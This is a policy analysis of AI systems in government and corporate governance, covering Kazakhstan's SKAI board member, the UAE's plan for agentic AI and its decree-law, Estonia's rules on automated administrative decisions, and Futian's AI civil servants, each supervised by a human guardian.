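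| System on a board of nine | Votes that follow its view | How often it decides the result if the others are evenly undecided | How often if each of the others is 90% likely to vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a vote, and nobody follows it | 1 | 27% | 0.5% |
| Has a vote, and two people follow it | 3 | 78% | 11% |
| Has no vote, and three people follow it | 3 | 78% | 11% |

The UAE's adviser could therefore have more authority in practice than SKAI without ever voting. Nobody outside the two bodies knows how often their members defer to the AI. The Cabinet's secretariat could find out by having ministers write down their positions on a sample of proposals before seeing the AI's advice.

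At Samruk-Kazyna, AI may also influence the papers that directors read. The fund's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* reports more than 35 AI agents working in areas such as procurement, finance and investment, all on a single platform called SKAI Assistant. The fund plans to extend them to its companies, and within two years it wants AI to support as many as 70% of decisions. A director might see that an investment proposal, a risk report and SKAI's assessment agree, and treat them as three independent opinions even though they all draw on the same data.

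The people who configure a system can influence its advice without telling it what to conclude. Suppose the board is considering buying a power station. An employee could ask SKAI to list the benefits for the country's energy supply, or to compare the purchase with repairing the stations the fund already owns. The employee could also upload last year's valuation and leave out a newer, lower one. Each choice could change the recommendation, and a director who saw only the recommendation would have no reason to suspect that it had been influenced.

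Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told the news agency Fergana that people would write SKAI's instructions and that the public would never learn the wording. This is a serious problem for a board that supervises management. If managers supply SKAI's documents and questions, they help shape the judgement of one of their own supervisors.

SKAI also has a conflict of interest because it depends on Kazakhtelecom's computers. The fund's directors must not vote on matters where they have a conflict, so the board would have to decide whether SKAI could vote on Kazakhtelecom's budget. Management would have less influence if the independent directors controlled SKAI's instructions and every director could question it separately.

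### Memory, speed and legal responsibility

Supporters have a good case for using AI in the boardroom. The longest-serving person on Samruk-Kazyna's board joined in July 2020, while SKAI has access to decisions going back to 2008. Directors could use it to find out that their predecessors rejected a similar project, and why. It can also read a long contract much faster than a director with another full-time job. The office of Kazakhstan's Prime Minister expects SKAI's accuracy and independence to reduce the influence of "human factors". A system that applied the same tests to every project would also make favouritism easier to spot.

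A system that learns from the fund's past decisions may also treat some bad practices as normal unless someone identifies which decisions were mistakes. Fergana describes years of public criticism of the fund's opaque procurement and of unqualified people in senior posts. In January 2022, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev ordered a review of the fund's operations.

An AI system can provide these benefits without a vote. In 2024, International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment company, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a board observer. Ospanov says it follows discussions live and offers data and recommendations. Because it has no vote, the company gets the analysis without having to explain who is responsible for a director that isn't a person.

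Kazakhstan has not solved that problem. *Kazakhstan establishes national platform under new AI legislation* (Usmanova, 2025) reports that the country's AI law treats AI systems as tools and holds owners, operators and users accountable according to their roles. SKAI has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it.

If the purchase of the power station passed by five votes to three, with SKAI in the majority, and the fund then lost a great deal of money, the three people who voted against would be exempt from liability. The fund could sue the four who voted in favour if they had acted in bad faith. SKAI cast the deciding vote, but no director is responsible for its vote. A court might hold SKAI's operator responsible for a faulty system, but that responsibility differs from a director's duty to judge whether the purchase was wise. The government, which is the fund's only shareholder and put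 SKAI on the board, would also have to pursue the claim.

SKAI's advice could even protect the four directors from liability. Kazakhstan's company law excuses directors for a business decision if they acted properly on up-to-date information and reasonably believed the decision would benefit the company. The four could cite SKAI's analysis as that information. This supports the critics' suspicion that an AI member can provide cover for a decision powerful people have already made. Managers who wanted the power station could word the question so that SKAI's analysis favoured it, and the directors could then point to its support. A court would need the full record of the instructions and documents given to SKAI to tell whether anyone had steered the advice.

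Investors may face a different risk, that a court annuls a board decision because of SKAI's part in it. A director who voted against a decision can challenge it in court if the board broke procedural rules, and the board's powers include large acquisitions and the terms of bond issues. Ospanov therefore advises investors doing business with the fund to consider getting a written promise of compensation if a decision is annulled for this reason.

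## Rules that let agents act across a whole government

A general rule can let every ministry use AI in its decisions without asking lawmakers about each system. The UAE and Estonia both adopted such rules in 2026. SKAI, by contrast, has one board seat, which a court could annul without affecting any other AI system in Kazakhstan. General rules may eventually matter more than the avatars and board seats, because a ministry that already has permission can automate a decision without announcing it.

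### The UAE's plan for half of government

On 23 April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that AI agents would run 50% of the government's sectors, services and operations within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him saying the change was for "autonomous execution and decision-making". He said AI models could already carry out a series of actions without human intervention, and AI would evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time.

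The announcement's boldest promise is real-time improvement. An agent that can improve the procedure for renewing trade licences, rather than just follow it, could change what people designed. For example, it might stop asking for a safety certificate because almost every applicant has one, and so miss the few who don't. The announcement didn't specify whether an official would approve such changes. It also called AI an "executive partner" that would support decisions, which is a weaker role than making them, so the official wording covers both recommending a result and issuing it.

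Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the plan, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. The government will assess ministers, directors general and their organisations on how well and how fast they adopt agents. The prime minister's criteria also include their understanding of the technology and mastery of AI tools, but he didn't list wrong decisions or successful appeals. However, Dubai Media Office reports that the rollout will proceed in phases, based on assessments of performance and impact.

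At the same meeting the Cabinet approved two data policies that agents will depend on. One makes digital records the official source of core data about people and companies. The other lets government bodies collect a fact once and share it. Without these, an agent renewing a licence would have to ask the applicant for a document that another ministry already holds. Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one register wrongly shows that a man's residence visa has expired, several agents could refuse him services on the same day, and he would need to find out which register was wrong before he could fix any of it.

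The Cabinet approved the first list of services in May. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, the list has separate categories for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The government also began a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. Each minister or head of a federal body leads a team that must move at least half of its services and operations to agents. The teams set their own targets and choose the indicators for judging the change.

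### Ways to count to 50%

The plan's target has no obvious unit. In April the target covered "sectors, services, and operations", and in May "services and operations". A sector could be the whole of health care, while an operation could be as small as approving an employee's leave.

The choice of unit makes a large difference. In Ukraine, 20 services accounted for 70% of requests through Diia. Suppose a federal body in the UAE has 100 services and receives a million requests a year in the same pattern, spread evenly among the 20 popular services and evenly among the other 80.

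| What the body moves to agents | Share of its services | Share of its requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of the 80 less popular services | 50% | 19% |
| 15 of the 20 most popular services | 15% | 53% |

The first choice meets a target based on services, but people would still make four-fifths of their requests the old way. The second meets a target based on requests but leaves 85 services unchanged.

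Neither count measures authority, because an agent that explains how to renew a passport and one that refuses to renew it could both count as a service moved to agents. A body could reach 50% without letting agents decide anything, or fall well short of it while agents refused thousands of people. It would be more useful for the public to know how many decisions agents issued without an official's approval and how many of those were later reversed.

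The assessment system encourages generous counting because a minister heads the team that chooses the indicators, and the government also judges that minister on how quickly the change happens. A minister who has an official check every visa refusal may look slower than a colleague who doesn't, even if the check prevents serious mistakes. The taskforce could reduce generous counting by imposing one definition on every federal body and having an outside auditor check the totals.

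### The November strategy and FedAI

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for AI agents and endorsed FedAI, a shared platform for building and running them. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's main targets, which give precise numbers for rather vaguely defined quantities.

| Target | What the number leaves unclear |
|---|---|
| Train 80,000 federal employees in AI | Whether a trained employee can recognise an agent's mistake |
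| Cut the time for government operations and for developing strategies by at least 50% | Whether the time includes correcting errors and hearing complaints |
| Improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90% | What the starting point is and how anyone will measure it |
| Run at least 90% of agentic AI models and systems on secure government infrastructure | Which systems will make up the rest |

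The government's accuracy target may mean that errors should fall by 90%, for example from ten in every 100 cases to one. It can't mean a 90% rise in the share of correct results, at least for a service that already works reasonably well, because officials who now get 90 cases out of 100 right would have to get 171 right. To prove that errors had fallen by 90%, a ministry would first have to find out how many mistakes its officials make today.

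FedAI, the most practical part of the strategy, gives federal bodies access to models and tools from a first group of 17 partners, from the UAE and abroad, and lets them share what they build. A small agency could use a document reader that a large ministry has already paid for and tested. But sharing tools would also spread their faults. If the document reader confused the day and the month on certain foreign certificates, every body that used it would make the same mistake, though the government could also fix it everywhere at once.

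By the end of November the government had a list of services, a training programme, a strategy and a first set of suppliers. Mira, its planned assistant for the public, was due in March 2027. There was no public count of the services agents were already running, and no published example of a decision an agent had issued. With about 17 months left until the deadline, the plan could still succeed, but so far there is only evidence of preparation.

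### What the decree-law permits

Al Amir reported on 8 December 2026 that the Cabinet had issued the federal decree-law on AI in government. The decree-law lets federal bodies use AI when they carry out their legal functions and make decisions, without amending the law behind each function.

This removes a legal obstacle. A law on trade licences might give "the director" the power to refuse a licence, and a company could argue that a refusal produced by software was invalid because the director never considered it. Estonia dealt with this field by field from 2019, whereas the UAE has dealt with it for all federal bodies at once. The advantage of the UAE's approach is that the same safeguards apply everywhere, but lawmakers no longer have to consider whether a particular kind of decision is suitable for automation.

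The decree-law also states that AI cannot replace a federal body and that using it does not delegate the body's powers. A ministry therefore can't escape responsibility by blaming its software, but the provision doesn't limit how much control an agent has over the results in practice.

The ban on AI exercising discretionary powers considerably narrows the plan announced in April. "Autonomous decision-making" can lawfully cover bound decisions, such as renewing a licence for a company that meets every condition. In discretionary cases, an agent may analyse the file and recommend a result, but an official must decide. A government can still move half of its services to agents, because many services involve no discretion. The law permits something like what Estonia's unemployment insurance system already does, but on a much larger scale.

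Federal bodies must assess and classify the risks of each AI system before and during its use. Human oversight must be proportionate to those risks, how the body uses the system and how independently the system works. This is consistent with The National's account of compulsory human review if review can mean checking a sample when the risk is low.

Sampling works better for errors that share a cause than for unrelated ones. Suppose an agent renews 10,000 licences, 200 of them wrongly, and an official checks 100 at random. She can expect to find about two errors. If all 200 have the same cause, two may be enough to reveal it, and the ministry can then search for the rest. If each has a different cause, the other 198 will probably go unnoticed. A ministry that relies on samples therefore needs an easy way for people to report unusual cases.

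### Who decides what counts as discretion

The strength of the ban on discretionary decisions depends on how discretion is defined, and discretion is harder to define than the decree-law's wording suggests.

Suppose a law gives a ministry discretion by saying it "may" waive the fine for renewing a licence late. The ministry writes an internal rule to waive the fine if the company is less than 30 days late and has never been late before, and an agent applies the rule to every case. The ministry could argue that its officials exercised their discretion when they wrote the rule and that the agent merely carries it out. But if an owner renewed on day 31 because she was in hospital, no official would have considered her reason, even though the law allows it.

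Other laws don't explicitly give officials a choice, but they use words that require judgement. A law might grant a licence to any applicant with "suitable premises". The ministry must issue the licence once someone has decided that a basement is suitable, so the decision looks bound. But deciding whether the basement is suitable takes judgement, and an agent that reads photographs and floor plans could do that in a few seconds.

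In practice, the ministry that builds the system will be the first to classify the decision. It has a reason to classify doubtful cases as bound, because the government assesses its minister on speed. The same ministry also classifies the system's risk, which influences how much oversight the system needs. US agencies also classify their own uses of AI under memorandum M-25-21, and the health department put almost none of its uses in the strictest category.

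The Cabinet can prevent this. Al Amir reports that it will issue general regulations and may add controls for particular bodies, sectors or activities. A published list of the decisions that agents may issue, like the one under Estonia's tax law, would settle most doubts before anyone built a system. The Cabinet should also specify in the list how to treat an internal rule that turns a discretionary power into a fixed formula. Otherwise, a ministry could automate almost anything by writing the formula first.

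Even a perfect definition would leave recommendations alone, and an overloaded official may still approve them without considering what the agent left out.

The duty to inform people could help here, because it applies even when an official makes the final decision. If AI played a substantive role in preparing a decision or procedure with legal consequences, a federal body must tell the people affected. The humanities grantees in the United States had to sue before they learned how ChatGPT had rated their projects. Under a rule like this, they should have learned of ChatGPT's role without going to court.

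The notice's usefulness will depend on its contents and timing. Imagine that an agent ranks 500 applications for a business grant and an official reads only the first 100. The applicant ranked 340th receives a refusal signed by an official. The agent didn't refuse her, but nobody read her application because of its ranking, so its role was surely substantive. A notice that mentions only "AI assistance" would give her nothing to challenge. If she learned from the notice, before the deadline for an objection, that an agent had ranked her 340th and what information it had used, she could point out that it had misread her accounts.

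The decree-law preserves existing rights to complain, object and ask for a review. As reported, its provisions don't settle what happens to a decision if a ministry breaks the new rules. A court might annul a refusal because an agent exercised discretion or because nobody told the applicant about the agent. Or it might treat the missing notice as a minor fault and let the refusal stand, which would make the duty to inform much less valuable.

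### Estonia's logging permits

Estonia's Supreme Court held that logging permits the state had issued automatically were unlawful because the system ignored local conditions.

For example, two plots may have trees of the same species and age, and the same entries in the register. One of them borders a stream where a rare bird nests, but no one has recorded the nest. A program that compares the entries with fixed limits will approve logging on both plots. An official who knew the area, or who had to consider the surroundings before signing, might have approved only one.

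The case also weakens the common assumption that favourable decisions are safe to automate, because they can affect people other than the applicant. Estonia's early systems issued favourable decisions and left the rest to officials, on the sensible view that people rarely suffer from getting what they asked for. A logging permit gives the forest's owner no reason to complain, but the neighbours may object strongly and may not learn of it until the trees have gone. The UAE's list of services for businesses could raise the same problem, since a permit for one company can affect everyone who lives near it.

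The court also considered future, more advanced systems. In *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026), an opinion on the government's bill, the University of Tartu's law faculty cites the judgment for the point that important decisions by self-learning algorithms may need specific authorisation in law. This is separate from the objection that the logging system left out relevant facts, since a self-learning system might take account of every fact and still need parliament's permission.

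### A general power for Estonian authorities

Estonia's government wanted to replace its piecemeal permissions with one rule in the Administrative Procedure Act. An earlier attempt lapsed when parliament's term ended. New, very permissive drafts followed between August 2025 and February 2026.

Under the version that the law faculty reviewed, an authority with the power to issue a decision could choose whether an official or a program would issue it, even if no other law mentioned automation. This included discretionary decisions and decisions involving vague legal terms. The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs explained that software could exercise discretion if people had turned the relevant considerations into rules beforehand. It gave the example of a program that decides whether to charge interest on unpaid tax based on how late the payment was, whether the taxpayer had been late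 before, and the rest of the taxpayer's record.

This works the same way as the hypothetical UAE rule on late licences. Its advantage is that two taxpayers with the same record get the same result, which isn't always true when they deal with different officials. But it covers only the reasons that someone thought of in advance. The ministry responded that a person could always ask an official to check the decision.

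The law faculty objected mainly on constitutional grounds. Under Estonia's constitution, the state may exercise power only on the basis of law, and the law must be more precise the more deeply a decision affects someone's basic rights. The draft treated a program that formats a letter the same as one that closes a business. In the faculty's view, parliament would appear to have authorised automation but would actually have let each authority decide how far it went.

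The faculty also argued that automated and human decisions are different in kind. In its view, an official weighs the facts, explains why some mattered more than others and can be held personally responsible, whereas a program sorts cases into predefined categories, and people can be held responsible only for its design. This underestimates how well simple programs can be explained. Anyone who can read the rules of the unemployment insurance system can fully explain its refusals, while many officials could not fully explain their own. The argument is much stronger against systems that learn from data. The draft deliberately did not distinguish between technologies, so a permission that seemed reasonable for a three-line rule would also have covered a language model.

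The faculty cited SyRI as a warning. This Dutch system combined data from many public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that it violated the right to private life, because people could not find out which risk indicators it used and the law gave the state too much freedom to combine their data. The faculty also linked SyRI to families who lost benefits and even custody of their children. Those harms came mainly from a separate Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, so the judgment is better evidence than the families' experience. The court's reasoning applies to a general power too, because people can't learn from a law that merely allows automation what a particular system will do with their data.

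Some objections were more practical. The ministry had not estimated what the systems would cost to run and secure, and wrote that the effects would depend on how widely authorities used them. The draft let each authority choose its own technology. The faculty considered this a security risk because hostile states might attack the systems or companies might install software that served other interests. FedAI is one way to address that risk, but it makes many bodies depend on the same platform. The draft also allowed automated decisions based on sensitive personal data, such as health records, if the person consented. The faculty doubted that consent to a public authority is usually voluntary, because someone who needs a disability benefit can hardly refuse.

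### The compromise of June 2026

By its second reading, the bill had become much stricter. It barred automated decisions wherever the law left room for discretion or used a vague term, unless another law expressly allowed them. The constitutional committee of Estonia's parliament recorded the final bargaining in its minutes of 4 June (Riigikogu põhiseaduskomisjon, 2026).

The ministry now considered the limit on vague terms too strict, because such terms are common and the limit could block harmless automation. The committee voted six to none, with one abstention, to accept the ministry's proposal to keep the limit only for discretionary decisions. The opposition party Isamaa wanted a complete ban on automation for both discretion and vague terms, but the committee rejected that by six votes to one. The Riigikogu later passed the bill by 46 votes to seven, with two abstentions.

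Estonia, the UAE and Germany's federal government now draw the line in different places:

| Kind of decision | UAE federal bodies | Estonian authorities | German federal authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, with clear conditions | AI may take part in the decision under general permission | A program may decide under general permission | A program may decide if a specific provision allows it |
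| Bound, but dependent on a vague term | Unclear until the Cabinet or a court defines discretion | A program may decide under general permission | An official must decide if the term leaves room for assessment |
| Discretionary | AI may only analyse and recommend | A program may decide if a specific law allows it | An official must decide |

The middle row may be the most important. Suppose a law lets someone apply late if she had "a good reason". The authority must accept her application if the reason was good, so it has no discretion in the ordinary sense. Under the adopted wording, a program could read her doctor's letter, decide that a week of flu was not a good enough reason and reject the application, with no further law needed. Language models can make this kind of judgment, which fixed-rule software could not, so the committee removed the limit just as it was becoming relevant.

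The ministry's concern about overreach was reasonable, because many terms that look vague have a settled meaning after years of court decisions, and a complete ban would force officials to repeat routine checks. A narrower rule might have allowed automation only where an authority had published its interpretation of the term. People could then have challenged the interpretation itself, and the courts could have corrected it for everyone.

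Parliament keeps a say in whether discretionary decisions are automated. If the government wants a program to decide who may build near a lake, it will have to propose a law, and members can ask what the program would take into account. This answers a large part of the faculty's objection. How well it works will depend on those laws, since a single clause allowing automation across a whole ministry would satisfy the rule with little scrutiny.

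### The right to be heard by an official

Estonia's main safeguard is that a case moves from the automated procedure to an official when a person asks to be heard. Authorities must tell people about this right, and the committee corrected the wording so that it clearly covers both applicants and other parties to the case.

This protection applies earlier in the process than most of those in the UAE's decree-law. An objection after a refusal can take weeks, and the claimant may have no income while she waits. A conversation with an official before the decision can prevent the mistake. If an employer has wrongly recorded a resignation, for instance, the worker could explain this before the unemployment insurance program refuses her benefit.

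But she would need to know about the entry. If she expects to be paid, a general notice that she may speak to someone won't prompt her to do so. Before any refusal, the authority could send her a short message stating the fact that would count against her, such as "Your employer reported that you resigned." The Riigikogu says the act gives people clear information on why an authority made a decision about them and how to challenge it. Explaining a decision after it is made is easier, but less useful to her than a message beforehand.

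The law faculty raised a related problem under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The regulation generally protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. Countries can legislate exceptions if they provide suitable safeguards, including the chance to contest the decision. The faculty doubted that an offer of "personal contact" made clear that the official had to be able to review the result. The wording could be met by an employee who can only explain the program's answer, which would defeat the purpose of the contact.

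When the faculty wrote its opinion, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, so Estonian authorities can use their new power for some time before the stricter rules apply.

The committee spent much of its meeting on the smaller question of whether an automated decision needs an electronic seal. A seal shows which institution a document came from and when it was sealed. The ministry explained that many decisions now exist first as database entries. It gave the example of the motor vehicle tax, where the entry shows the amount, the taxpayer and the payment dates, and the decision is already valid. The system creates and seals a document only when someone downloads it.

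The Supreme Court's administrative law chamber asked parliament to require the seal. The chamber's chair, Ivo Pilving, co-wrote *A Kratt as an Administrative Body*. One concern was that a seal added at download may not show when the authority made the decision, which can matter if the law has since changed. The ministry replied that every decision must carry its date anyway and that falsifying one is a crime. The committee settled on requiring a seal except where the law allows an authority to notify people informally.

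The dispute matters in practice because no official remembers making an automated decision. If a taxpayer claims that the amount in the database was different last month, the records are the only evidence. For systems that change often, it would also help to record which version of the program produced the result. A seal doesn't show the version unless the authority includes it in the document.

### Futian's AI civil servants and their guardians

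Futian, a central district of the Chinese city of Shenzhen, gave its systems less power despite their grander title, "AI civil servants". It introduced 70 of them in February 2025, built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to handle about 240 kinds of task. They correct the format of official documents, draft enforcement papers and send residents' requests to the right department. Most of this work is informing or recommending, and officials remain responsible for decisions.

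Agents come closest to acting alone when they send requests to departments. The district reported that accuracy had risen from about 70% to 95%, which would reduce misdirected requests from 300 per thousand to 50. That is a large improvement for residents, but someone whose complaint about a gas smell is still misdirected may wait dangerously long.

Each system has a human guardian, an official who supervises it and answers for its work. If an AI-drafted enforcement paper accuses the wrong shopkeeper, the guardian can't blame the machine for the mistake. The UAE and Estonia hold the institution responsible, which gives a citizen someone to sue but may leave no particular employee feeling obliged to look for faults. Naming a guardian makes one person responsible for doing so. Estonia is trying something similar for private agents. Its government approved the creation of identity codes for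 them in November 2026, and Деловые ведомости reported that one aim was to connect each agent's actions to a specific person.

A guardian can reasonably answer only for what she can control. If her system directs 2,000 requests a day, checking each for 20 seconds would take her more than 11 hours. She can check a sample, read complaints, report faults and make sure that urgent subjects such as gas leaks go to a person first. She can't vouch for every result or influence how DeepSeek trains its models. A district that punished her for each error would be protecting the managers who chose the system and set her workload. For the role to be more than nominal, Futian would have to give guardians time for these checks and the power to switch a system off without asking the manager who wanted it.
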